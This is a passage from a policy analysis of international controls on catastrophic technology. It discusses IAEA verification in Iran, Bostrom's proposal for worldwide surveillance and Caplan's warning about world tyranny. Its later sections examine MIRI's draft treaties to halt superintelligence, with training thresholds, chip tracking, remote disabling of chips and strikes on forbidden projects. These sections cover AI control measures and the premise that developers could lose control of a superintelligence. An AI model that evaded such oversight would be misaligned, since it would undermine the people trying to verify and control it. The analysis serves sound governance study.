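The "strong" rating is too generous for Iran since June 2025. Inspectors cannot observe the bombed plants or the uranium, and the Council is deadlocked over new penalties. Rost's own label "strained" fits better, since it describes a system whose weaknesses existing mechanisms cannot repair. "Strong" may still be right for most other countries, where inspectors count nuclear material every year without incident.

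Rost also mostly measures how well states answer to the inspection system. The agency's own accountability is more mixed. The Board appoints the director-general with the General Conference's approval, and members control the budget, so governments have plenty of influence, but an inspected state that believes the Board has judged it unfairly has very little. Rost partly covers this problem under another measure, non-domination, and rates the system "strained" because states without nuclear weapons have little control over enforcement.

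Rost's main doubt about copying the agency is technical. Inspectors can count centrifuges and detect traces of uranium, whereas a test can show that an AI system has a dangerous ability but cannot prove that it lacks one. An agency that counted chips and data centres would avoid some of this difficulty, but the count would not reveal what the chips had computed. If inspectors return to Isfahan, they can weigh the uranium and see how much is missing, but if they returned to a data centre after a year, they might find every chip in place and still not know whether someone had trained a forbidden system there and copied it elsewhere.

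### When members supply the force

Keeping inspectors separate from the use of force has preserved some of their usefulness. Trump and Pezeshkian both accepted the agency as supervisor in their June memorandum, and would have been much less likely to do so if the agency had ordered the bombing. Iran also still admits inspectors to Bushehr.

The separation did not protect the inspectors from the bombing, which forced them to stop work and leave, and it has not convinced Iran that they are harmless. Iran told the agency in November 2026 that talks on resuming inspections could not proceed while Trump threatened further attacks, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). On 29 November Eslami said the agency could not demand inspections while it refused to condemn the strikes. The agency cannot promise that honest answers will not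 lead to another attack, because it does not control the member states that would carry one out.

The Jewish Press' *Debunking Iran's Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026) argues that no clause of the treaty lets Iran suspend inspections until the agency issues a political statement, and that openness is the surest protection against attack. The legal point is sound, and Grossi has also insisted that Iran cannot suspend its agreement under any circumstances. The claim about openness is less convincing, since near-daily inspections did not prevent the attacks on the plants in 2025. But hiding the uranium is also dangerous for Iran, because governments that cannot see it may assume the worst.

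Supporters of a single enforcer could cite Iran as evidence. Its stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent grew while inspectors watched and reported, and two governments eventually used force without the Security Council's authority. A body with its own force could have acted earlier, under agreed rules and with a warning to its own inspectors. But if it had bombed Iran, it too would have made verification harder. Inspectors had checked 98 per cent of the most dangerous uranium before the strikes and have checked none of it since. A host country would also have more reason to shut out inspectors whose own organisation might bomb it.

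A smaller reform would be to withhold exact locations from member states. The director-general could certify to the Board that inspectors had counted the uranium and report the amount without revealing its location. The Board would have to take more on trust, and the secretariat would need to guard its files better than it apparently did in 2025.

Penalising a member that attacks an inspected site would be harder. After Israel bombed a safeguarded Iraqi reactor in 1981, the General Conference ended the agency's technical help to Israel, and in 1982 it rejected the Israeli delegation's credentials. The United States walked out and withheld its contributions until the following year. Savage Minds' *Iran’s Nuclear Standoff* reports that in June 2026 Iranian diplomats cited declassified American documents as proof that Washington had threatened the agency's budget to prevent Israel's full suspension.

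States could instead promise not to attack each other's inspected sites. India and Pakistan signed such an agreement in 1988 and have exchanged lists of their nuclear facilities every January since 1992. Each can risk revealing those locations partly because it could answer an attack with nuclear weapons, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Iran and most other inspected states to have.

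## Bostrom's proposal for worldwide surveillance and preventive policing

The IAEA can concentrate on a limited number of sites because a nuclear weapon needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who then directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, considered what governments would have to do if an equally destructive weapon needed nothing rare. He concluded that inspecting sites would not be enough. Every government would need to be able to watch everyone in its territory, and some global authority would have to compel the governments that refused.

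### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are moderately harmful or mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He thinks humanity has so far avoided drawing a black ball by luck, and that it could not un-invent such a technology if it drew one.

Bostrom's main illustration is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard realised that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set one off by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, and somebody else would soon have made the same discovery. Governments could not have confiscated all the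 world's glass, metal and batteries. Sooner or later a few people would have destroyed cities out of hatred, for ransom or just to see what happened.

The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that, if technology keeps developing, it will reach a level at which the devastation of civilisation is extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation Bostrom means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, which would now be about 1.2 billion people, or the loss of more than half of world GDP for over a decade. The default condition has three parts:

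- States cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from committing a serious crime, even one that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose.
- The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

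Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He describes four types of vulnerability.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people can cause it | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | Powerful states can devastate civilisation and have strong incentives to do so | Nuclear weapons that reward whoever strikes first |
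| 2b | A great many people each do a little damage for their own benefit | Global warming several times worse than the real one |
| 0 | People use a technology in good faith without knowing how dangerous it is | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet |

### Ruling out the alternatives

The hypothesis assumes that technology keeps developing and that all three parts of the default condition persist. There are therefore four possible responses: restrict technology, change people's motives, improve policing or improve global governance. Bostrom argues that the first two cannot provide general protection.

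A complete halt to technological development would require people everywhere to stop inventing. Bostrom considers this unrealistic, and so harmful that it would itself be an existential catastrophe. He does favour slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, which gives more time but does not solve the problem if destruction remains easier than defence.

Changing motives would help even less against a Type 1 weapon. Bostrom suggests that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows whether the weapon would let one person kill a million people or a billion, so the number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation could be one or many thousands. On a scale of powers of ten, halving the number of willing attackers lowers that number by only 0.3. If the number needed is equally likely to fall anywhere on that scale within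 a range three to six powers of ten wide, the halving would change the outcome in 5 to 10 per cent of cases.

Narrower measures also have gaps. Censorship cannot stop others from making the same discovery, controls on materials fail when the materials are widely available, and punishment does not deter people who are willing to die.

The remaining options, policing and global governance, address different types of vulnerability. Only policing can stop a lone attacker in time, but a state that controls its own citizens well could still launch a first strike, which only global governance can prevent. Some dangers require both. If one release of a pathogen anywhere could kill billions, every country would need to monitor its population, and the rest of the world would have to compel any country that refused, even one whose constitution protected privacy. Bostrom compares such a country to a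 failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists.

The argument is weakest for Type 0, because even well-coordinated states would have chosen to go ahead in those cases. Bostrom therefore claims only that policing and governance together would stabilise most vulnerabilities. A single authority could make a Type 0 disaster more likely if it approved a dangerous experiment and no country was free to object.

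### The high-tech panopticon

Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what very intensive policing could look like. The name comes from Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard could see into every cell. In Bostrom's scenario, everyone wears a "freedom tag" (a deliberately Orwellian name) around the neck, with microphones and multidirectional cameras. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software classifies the wearer's hand movements, surroundings and nearby objects.

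If the software detects suspicious activity, it sends the feed to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can question the wearer through the tag, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places where other sensors can monitor them, which include most buildings and vehicles.

Bostrom says that monitoring everyone would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP if the price fell to about $140 per person per year, though he does not claim to know the actual cost. For today's 8.3 billion people, that would be about $1.2 trillion a year. He says the system would plausibly save money at that price even if it never prevented a catastrophe, because it could nearly eliminate many ordinary crimes. The saving therefore depends on using the system for much more than weapons of mass destruction.

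Mistakes would affect many people. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would be at least 8,300 people today. He predicts that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. At that rate, catching all 8,300 would put 830,000 innocent people in prison. He also mentions a milder option in which only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" would wear tags. Like Yassin Kadi, they could struggle to answer evidence they had not seen.

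Bostrom's safeguards include blurring intimate parts of the body and hiding names and faces until they are needed for an investigation. Software and human supervisors would monitor the officers. In another version, the software would send anonymised footage to 100 randomly chosen citizens, and the authorities would see it only if at least ten of the citizens thought it deserved a closer look. He also suggests "structured transparency", under which several independent parties must consent before the system operates and each official receives only the information they need. He sees no fundamental technical barrier to this but leaves open how likely it is to work in practice.

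He also leaves open who these parties would be, although the protection from requiring their consent depends heavily on this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five parties must all consent, and each has a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt and a 5 per cent chance of not responding in time. If the chances are independent, all five are corrupt in only 1 case in 100,000, but at least one fails to respond in 23 per cent of emergencies. If one government secretly controls all five, the chance that they are all corrupt rises to 10 per cent.

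### What Bostrom recommends

Bostrom says the hypothesis provides a "pro tanto" reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, meaning a reason that counts in their favour but that others may outweigh. He does not recommend building the panopticon, and he expressly declines to judge whether stronger surveillance and global governance would be desirable overall. The risks he lists include despots protecting themselves from rebellion and majorities imposing their views on everyone. He writes that if a harmful ideology or interest group captured a world government, it could permanently end political progress.

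Bostrom suggests starting with partial measures, mostly in biotechnology. Governments could license amateur experimenters and check the backgrounds of laboratory staff. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so customers would not need their own synthesis machines. But he warns that such measures cover only some dangers, and that anyone able to influence policing or global governance should consider that fundamental changes in those areas may be the only general protection.

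Bostrom also argues against waiting until a black ball appears, because a surveillance system would take years to build and a published discovery might leave only hours or days to respond. One option is to build the system in advance and keep most of it switched off. Bostrom concedes that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", a system that someone could use for oppression simply by switching it on.

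Bostrom's argument leaves largely open who should control the global authority. Either powerful international institutions or a single superpower able to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency would satisfy it. He notes that the vulnerable world hypothesis by itself does not require the authority to use only fully legitimate means. His case for the authority therefore rests on only one of Buchanan and Keohane's three legitimacy criteria, comparative benefit.

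### Tyranny with no outside world

The economist Bryan Caplan had already argued that a world government could be more dangerous than the threats it was meant to prevent. He made the argument in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's edited book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Caplan observes that Stalin and Mao held power until they died, even while millions starved, so misery alone does not bring down a totalitarian regime. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany. The Soviet Union and China changed when new leaders lost faith in the system, largely, Caplan thinks, because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier.

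A totalitarian regime that shuts out foreign influence falls behind its rivals and may eventually lose a war. A world government would have no rivals and no better-run neighbours for its officials to envy, so it could stagnate indefinitely. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that people harmed by a world government's policies would have nowhere else to go.

Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within 1,000 years and last for at least another 1,000. His estimate drops to 0.1 per cent if the number of countries does not fall, and rises to 25 per cent if only one country remains. He admits that these figures involve guesswork. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a page from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the chance of such a regime below 1 per cent but describes its calculation as highly simplified.

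Caplan's estimates rest on little historical evidence. He acknowledges that the collapse of the Soviet bloc counts as roughly one observation. North Korea has bordered a much richer and freer country for decades without liberalising, so the example of a freer neighbour is not always enough to bring change. But foreign armies ended Nazi rule, and Vietnam's army drove out the Khmer Rouge in 1979, whereas a world government would face no foreign armies.

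Countries could continue to exist under Bostrom's scheme. If the global authority dealt only with weapons of mass destruction, its members could still differ in wealth and freedom, and people could still compare them. But the authority's role might expand. Caplan warns that even a world environmental agency with enough power to achieve its goals would end up running much of its members' domestic policy.

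Caplan does not think better surveillance would make totalitarianism last longer. In his view, the main threat to such a regime is a secret sceptic who rises to the top, and cameras would not detect private doubts. Bostrom's tags might, because they would also record what officials said at home. A tag would have recorded the conversation about the country's future that Mikhail Gorbachev recalled having with his wife the night before he became Soviet leader. He said they talked in the garden because they feared their house was bugged.

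In an exchange reported in the chapter, Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the existing system does, and that one country might use a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology to conquer the others. Caplan replied that a world government would almost certainly begin as a democracy but might not remain one, and that no country could keep such a breakthrough to itself for long enough to conquer the rest. If Bostrom is right about conquest, keeping many separate countries is less safe than Caplan's 0.1 per cent implies. Hughes (2008), in *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, similarly objected that critics of government tend to overlook the risks of anarchy.

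Caplan concedes that if humanity were really doomed without decisive action, a small chance of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil. But he objects that people have often exaggerated dangers and then taken drastic measures that did more harm.

### Who gets to decide

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) object to scholars such as Bostrom choosing which risks everyone else should take. Whether to accept a risk of tyranny to avoid a catastrophe depends on values as well as probabilities. Cremer and Kemp, who both worked in Bostrom's field, describe it as small, unrepresentative, concentrated around a few elite universities and dependent on very rich donors. They want assemblies of ordinary citizens to deliberate on the field's policy recommendations before governments adopt them.

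Cremer and Kemp also describe surveillance and preventive policing as Bostrom's "preferred solution", which overstates his position. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* also criticises Bostrom, and its writer admitted to having been "a little sloppy" on a similar point when a reader defended him. But Cremer and Kemp note that Bostrom published in a policy journal, listed policy implications and promoted the idea in a TED talk, so it is fair to treat the panopticon as something he asked policymakers to consider seriously.

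Public approval would be a weak safeguard if governments sought it during a panic. The US Patriot Act, which greatly expanded police and intelligence powers, became law 45 days after the September 11 attacks. It passed the Senate by 98 votes to 1 and the House by 357 to 66. An assembly that met in calmer times might set stricter limits, which partly supports Bostrom's advice not to wait for a crisis. The assembly could decide who should control a surveillance system and when the system must shut down. It could not easily debate a particular black ball, because explaining the danger to hundreds of citizens would spread the secret, a problem Szilard would also have faced.

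Cremer and Kemp propose banning or pausing dangerous technologies instead. They cite a 1976 treaty against using weather modification as a weapon, which seems to have curtailed research. Bostrom also supports some targeted restraint, for example on bioweapons and on an easier method of enriching uranium, so the two sides disagree less about bans than it first appears. The harder cases are technologies that nobody knows to be dangerous until it is too late, or that people can use at home. Banning those would require a great deal of surveillance.

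### Surveillance and its other uses

Governments often keep emergency powers after an emergency and use them for other purposes. The Patriot Act, for example, allowed police to carry out searches and disclose them only afterwards. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found that of 11,129 requests for such searches in 2013, only 51 concerned terrorism and 9,401 concerned drugs. Cremer and Kemp call the underlying habit the "Stomp Reflex", in which officials respond to a threat by asserting authority and avoiding scrutiny. Their own example, PRISM, is weaker. They trace this National Security Agency programme, which Edward Snowden exposed in 2013, to the Patriot Act, but its main legal basis was a 2008 law.

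The purpose of an international system could change in the same way. UNSCOM compiled files to search buildings in Iraq for weapons, and American planners reportedly used them to help choose bombing targets. A worldwide archive of everyone's movements and conversations would be far more useful than those files to anyone who wanted to blackmail a judge, follow a journalist or win an election.

Bostrom accepts that the risk of tyranny is real, but argues that surveillance is spreading anyway because it is cheap and convenient. He suggests that a careful project started in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one that frightened governments would otherwise start in a crisis. That would reduce the overall risk of tyranny only if the careful system replaced the dangerous one. The careful system could also give a later government the cameras and software it needed for repression, and Bostrom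 concedes that even an uncorrupted system might inspire others with weaker safeguards.

Cremer and Kemp add that there is little evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States. This is less relevant to the panopticon, which would monitor what people do with their hands as well as their phone records. Their stronger objection is that militaries, large technology companies and powerful states create many of the most dangerous technologies and would probably also run the surveillance.

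### Catastrophe against tyranny over 50 years

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows which assumptions matter most. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 0.5 per cent a year without the regime of surveillance and global enforcement. The regime prevents 90 per cent of that risk but brings a 0.3 per cent yearly chance of lasting tyranny. Either outcome counts as a loss of 100.

Over 50 years, the chance of catastrophe without the regime is 1 − 0.995^50, or 22.2 per cent. With the regime it falls to 2.5 per cent, but the chance of tyranny is 1 − 0.997^50, or 13.9 per cent. Multiplying each chance by 100 and ignoring the small chance that both happen gives the first row of the table. Each of the other rows changes one assumption.

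| Assumption | Expected loss without the regime | Expected loss with it | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 22.2 | 16.4 | Regime |
| Yearly chance of catastrophe is 0.1%, not 0.5% | 4.9 | 14.4 | No regime |
| Regime prevents only half the risk of catastrophe | 22.2 | 25.7 | No regime |
| Tyranny is three times as bad as catastrophe | 22.2 | 44.3 | No regime |
| Yearly chance of tyranny is 0.03%, not 0.3% | 22.2 | 4.0 | Regime |
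| Without the regime, tyranny still has a 0.2% yearly chance | 31.7 | 16.4 | Regime |

The 0.03 per cent figure is roughly Caplan's 25 per cent spread evenly over 1,000 years. His estimate covers only tyrannies that last at least 1,000 years, and a shorter one could still be terrible. The last row represents Bostrom's reply that tyranny might arise anyway. That reply helps his case only if the surveillance regime does not simply add its own risk of tyranny to the existing risk.

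When the yearly chances are small, the regime is the better option if, approximately, the chance of catastrophe times the share of catastrophes it prevents exceeds the chance of tyranny it adds times how bad tyranny is relative to catastrophe. Bostrom gives no yearly chance of catastrophe, saying only that the strength of his argument is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. Someone who gave the hypothesis a 20 per cent chance, and expected a 0.5 per cent yearly risk of catastrophe if it were true, would be close to the table's second row, where the regime is the worse option.

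Whether a catastrophe or a lasting tyranny would be worse is a moral judgement. A catastrophe that just met Bostrom's threshold would leave 85 per cent of people alive and able to rebuild, while a lasting tyranny could harm many later generations. Caplan suggests that endless totalitarianism might be worse than extinction. Someone who thought that the catastrophe would probably be extinction, and that almost any life is better than none, would judge the catastrophe worse. Cremer and Kemp warn that expected-value calculations can make such personal judgements look objective, which is a good reason to vary the assumptions instead of relying on one result.

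The table also compares the regime only with doing nothing. If targeted controls prevented half of the catastrophes and added almost no risk of tyranny, the expected loss under the starting numbers would be 11.8, lower than the regime's 16.4. Worldwide surveillance would therefore have to do better than narrower measures, such as tighter control of DNA synthesis or monitoring of AI chips and the researchers who use them.

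## A treaty to halt superintelligence, run by the United States and China

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California, has drafted a treaty that would monitor AI chips and the researchers who use them, but not the rest of the population. Its staff believe that building superintelligence with present methods would probably cause human extinction, and that only a worldwide halt, perhaps lasting decades, can prevent this. They have published two versions of the treaty, which contain much the same bans but give different governments control of the body that enforces them.

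The earlier version, MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanied *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published in September 2025. That November, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, rewrote most of the governance rules. Both texts are examples for governments to negotiate over. The September treaty's drafters described themselves as "not well-versed in international law", so some of the gaps may be oversights.

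### From fifteen votes to two

The September treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a conference, an executive council and a secretariat. Every member state has one vote in the conference, which adopts the budget and elects ten of the council's 15 members for two-year terms. The United States, China, Russia, Britain and France hold the other five seats permanently, but none has a veto. Most council decisions need a simple majority. Since ten members make a quorum, six votes could be enough to change the limits on training.

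The November agreement puts a council of the United States and China, rather than a conference, in charge of a secretariat called the Coalition Technical Body. Both countries must agree to every council decision, and either can veto anything the Technical Body decides. They may add members or invite other states to their discussions, but MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the membership as "initially and perhaps ultimately" these two. Other states can send a representative to the division that classifies research, attend a review conference every three years and raise complaints.

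Scher and colleagues give practical reasons for the small council. No halt can work without the two countries that lead in AI, and two governments can change the rules faster than fifteen. Neither would have to accept majority votes that it expected to lose, which was one of the Soviet objections in 1946. Under the September treaty, eight other governments could order an inspection of an American or Chinese data centre. The November agreement removes that possibility, so the United States and China would find it easier to accept, though other countries would find it harder.

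MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the agreement to wartime alliances between rivals, such as the Western powers' alliance with the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany. The comparison makes cooperation between two hostile governments more believable, and nobody expected the Allies to give neutral countries a vote on strategy. But the longest of the seven alliances it lists lasted ten years, and the halt could last several times as long. The vetoes that the winners of the Second World War gave themselves on the UN Security Council have also outlasted the wartime alliance and are now 81 years old.

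### Training, chips and research

Developers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. The table shows the limits in the November agreement and how long 16 H100s, AI chips made by the American company Nvidia, would take to reach them.

| Operations | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval needed | Up to a week |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve in writing | A week to two years |
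| Above 10^24 | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine | More than two years |

The agreement also bans further training of an existing model beyond 10^23 operations, though people can keep using the models they have. These limits are low. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used about 3 × 10^24 operations to train its V3 model, and according to MIRI about 30 models had passed 10^25 by 2025.

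Governments would have 120 days to find every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s and move it to a facility declared to the Technical Body. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and are about as many as a well-funded university lab has in a cluster. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely for permitted work. Inspectors and cameras would monitor the facilities, and operators would have to switch off any chips that inspectors could not verify. The Technical Body could also require hardware that lets the council disable chips remotely.

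Any sale of machines for making AI chips would need the consent of both council members. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced ones, would therefore need Chinese permission to sell one to Japan.

A limit on operations would soon lose its effect if researchers kept finding more efficient methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10^24 operations today would take 10^22 in just over four years, and nobody would need permission to train it. In December 2025 MIRI published an analysis suggesting that the factor might be 60 for developers catching up with an existing system, which would shorten the time to just over one year.

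The November agreement therefore restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread across many sites, and on faster AI chips. If the Technical Body prohibits a line of research outright, governments must also stop people from publishing or teaching it. Work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, stays legal if it does not advance general abilities. The September treaty went further and restricted research into every approach to AI other than machine learning, the method behind current systems.

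American and Chinese officials could check compliance by interviewing researchers who had worked on restricted topics or now worked in nearby fields. The researcher's own government could supervise the interview, but the agreement does not mention a lawyer or a right to refuse. The two governments could also track where these people worked and place auditors in organisations that used to do AI research. The September treaty would also have tracked the researchers' whereabouts. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical researchers, although about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences.

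### Emergency changes and presumed intent

If waiting would pose a security risk, the Technical Body's Director-General can immediately change the limits on training, the size of cluster that owners must declare, and the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. This power is sensible because someone might publish a method overnight that makes small training runs dangerous. But nothing in the agreement stops the Director-General from issuing the same change again on day 31. The only countries that could prevent that are the United States and China, each of which has a veto.

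A clause in the definitions makes these changes more serious. It requires the parties to assume that anyone who develops AI without authorisation and beyond the training limits aims to create superintelligence, defined as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

The clause solves a real problem, because inspectors cannot determine a developer's aim by counting its chips. Barnard and colleagues' proposed ban on national uranium mines also avoided the need to prove intent, but it did not presume that a mine's owner was planning a nuclear war. The November agreement allows force against projects aimed at superintelligence, so presuming that aim also provides part of the justification for an attack.

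A university could be halfway through a training run of 5 × 10^21 operations, which needs no approval, when the Director-General lowers the threshold for approval to 10^21. If the university's staff miss the announcement and the run continues the next day, the parties must assume that they are trying to build a machine that could exterminate humanity, and the agreement gives them no procedure for showing otherwise. Nobody could justify bombing the university, because force must still be necessary and proportionate, but a government looking for a pretext would have one less thing to prove. The clause would still achieve most of its purpose if it required developers to stop at once and then let them rebut the presumption.

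### Strikes on forbidden projects

A state that suspects another party of cheating can demand an explanation, which is due within five days. If the state is not satisfied, it can go to the council, which can order more monitoring, make the offender give up its chips, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". These include sabotaging a project by hacking, seizing chips and bombing a data centre.

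But any party with credible evidence of a project aimed at superintelligence may take Protective Actions by itself, without waiting for the council, against a member of the coalition or a country that never joined. Except in an emergency, the acting party must try sanctions and diplomacy first. It must also limit harm to civilians, publish its reasons and stop when the threat ends. It may not use the attack to change a regime or take territory. The other parties promise not to retaliate against an action that meets these conditions.

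The council then reviews whether the attack was justified. Since its decisions need consensus, the United States or China could apparently block a finding that its own strike was unnecessary. The September treaty also lets states act alone, but its council decides by majority and reports to the conference, so it could condemn even a permanent member.

Scher and colleagues reply that states will defend themselves whatever a treaty contains, so it is better to state the conditions openly. Clear consequences may deter a secret project, and a government that has to publish its reasons may hesitate to act on bad ones. This is a good argument for having conditions, but not for letting the attacker veto the verdict.

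The legal basis is also weak. Scher and colleagues rely on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and most lawyers would not count training an AI system as an armed attack. A treaty cannot take away the rights of countries that have not signed it. Scher and colleagues cite Operation Desert Fox in Iraq and the June 2025 attacks on Iran among their precedents, but caution that a precedent shows only that governments can do something, not that it will work. In both cases, inspectors then went a long time without access to the sites that mattered.

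### Who could block, know and complain

The table applies the five questions for any design to both versions.

| Question | September treaty | November agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes the head? | Two thirds of the council | The United States and China, by agreement |
| Who can block a decision? | No single state, except for amendments | Either the United States or China |
| Who holds the intelligence? | The agency, which informs all parties if it finds a violation | The Technical Body, which gives everything to the United States and China |
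| Who commands force? | Whichever state acts | Whichever state acts |
| Where can an injured party complain? | States only, to the council | States only, to the council |

Under the November agreement, neither Washington nor Beijing could dismiss a Director-General on its own, as the United States in effect did to Bustani. But the Director-General serves four years and needs both governments' support for a second term. They also pay the whole regular budget. If they split it equally, either could threaten to withhold half, whereas the United States paid 22 per cent of the budget at the chemical weapons agency.

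The vetoes also cover surprise visits, which the agreement calls challenge inspections. The council must approve each one by consensus, so the United States and China could each block inspections of its own suspected sites. Scher and colleagues modelled this procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its council votes to stop it. If one government refused an inspection, the other would still suspect a violation and might resume its own programme, so the two would have a strong check on each other.

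Smaller countries would have no comparable power over the United States or China. The United States has about 350 million people and China about 1.4 billion, out of 8.3 billion worldwide, so the governments of 21 per cent of humanity would hold every vote on the council. Only Americans, about 4 per cent of humanity, could vote one of those governments out. Under the September treaty, the council's permanent members govern about a quarter of the world's people, and the whole council's share would pass 40 per cent if India won an elected seat. Every member state would also vote in that treaty's conference.

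The two council members could rewrite the agreement without the other parties' consent, because amendments take effect as soon as both agree. Under the September treaty, a single state can block an amendment by objecting. A state that disliked the new terms could leave the November agreement, but only after giving 12 months' notice and giving up or disabling its large chip clusters and its chip-making machines. It would remain a possible target after leaving.

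The rules on intelligence are the opposite of the one-way rule that Amorim's panel recommended for Iraq. The Technical Body must give the United States and China all its information, unfiltered, and they would combine it with their own intelligence. Each can therefore check the other without trusting the Technical Body. The burden falls mostly on third countries. A French company that wanted to train a medium-sized model would have to open its code and data to inspectors from the two countries where its main competitors are based. The inspectors could not take copies away, but either country could refuse approval without giving a reason, and there is no deadline for a decision. Under the September treaty, a request was approved automatically if the agency did not respond within 30 days, though the agency could extend that period, and the company's government could appeal against excessive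 delays.

Neither version gives firms or researchers a right of appeal. They can ask the research division to clarify or change the boundary of a ban, but the division does not have to agree. National courts might help, since each government would enforce the research bans at home. Scher and colleagues note that the US Constitution requires compensation for property the government takes. People in countries with weaker courts would have less protection. Whistleblowers have stronger safeguards than anyone else outside government, with anonymity, protection from retaliation and a promise of asylum.

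A third state in the coalition can complain to the council, but the country it is complaining about may hold a veto there. States outside the coalition have no right to complain. The Chemical Weapons Convention, from which Scher and colleagues borrowed much of their dispute procedure, encourages states to take disputes to the International Court of Justice. They mention this provision in their commentary but leave it out of the agreement.

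### The charge of authoritarianism

In July 2025, *Escaping the AI Safety Dystopia*, a post on a personal website, criticised an earlier paper by three of the four people who later wrote the November agreement. The post called their plan an "unsettlingly authoritarian roadmap" and warned that chip tracking, centralised data centres and built-in kill switches would invite corruption and abuse. The November agreement includes chip tracking and centralised data centres, and permits kill switches.

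Scher and colleagues accept that a government could misuse the agreement's power to centralise chips, monitor training and track researchers, but they argue that the present course is more dangerous. If a private company builds a superintelligence that obeys its owners, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world, with little to stop them from making their rule permanent. A halt would give the world time to decide how to govern such a system. They add that narrow authority, control by several countries and transparency would reduce the risk of abuse.

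When MIRI announced the agreement in November 2025, it promised a later post on the threat of authoritarianism. A year later, MIRI's list of technical governance posts had no title on that subject.

The comparison with the present course is reasonable, but it is least persuasive to people who share MIRI's main belief. Scher and colleagues expect developers to lose control of superintelligence, which would leave nobody to rule as a tyrant, so their case for a halt depends on preventing extinction. The danger of one to ten all-powerful owners matters more to people who think developers will keep control, and those people may prefer to regulate the owners instead of stopping the technology.

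The promised safeguards are also weaker in the agreement than in the reply. The agreement's limits on force are fairly narrow, but the Technical Body can redefine restricted research, and the council can amend the rest. Joint control would make it hard for one of the two powers to turn the Technical Body against a third country. It would not stop either power from using force on its own, or both from denying other countries chip-making machines to protect their own lead. As for transparency, the agreement requires publication only of the statement accompanying an attack. The Technical Body's tests of new models stay secret unless the Director-General thinks releasing the details may reduce the risk of extinction.

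### Would it be legitimate?

An arrangement can be better than the present course and still have no right to rule, for instance if it fails Buchanan and Keohane's test of comparison with feasible alternatives. Several critics doubt that a halt would even be better than the present course.

*The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, Persuasion's 2026 reply to a different treaty proposal, treats runaway superintelligence as a persistent theme of science fiction, though it accepts that advanced AI needs regulation. Fiction can describe a real danger, but if the danger of runaway superintelligence is remote, very little justifies a body with these powers.

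Others question whether the controls would work. *Local detours on a narrow path*, a 2025 criticism of a similar plan, argues that Chinese regulators usually serve political or industry interests. One of its examples is the financial regulator that stopped the technology company Ant Group from selling shares in 2020 after pressure from the central authorities. The November agreement depends on each country's own agency to punish forbidden research, so a Chinese agency might ignore a project that China's leaders wanted. Foreign interviews, whistleblowers and American intelligence would catch some of these cases. An American agency could come under similar pressure from the White House. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from the University of Pennsylvania, concludes that traditional arms control does not suit AI that matches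 people across all cognitive domains. One of its suggestions is an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

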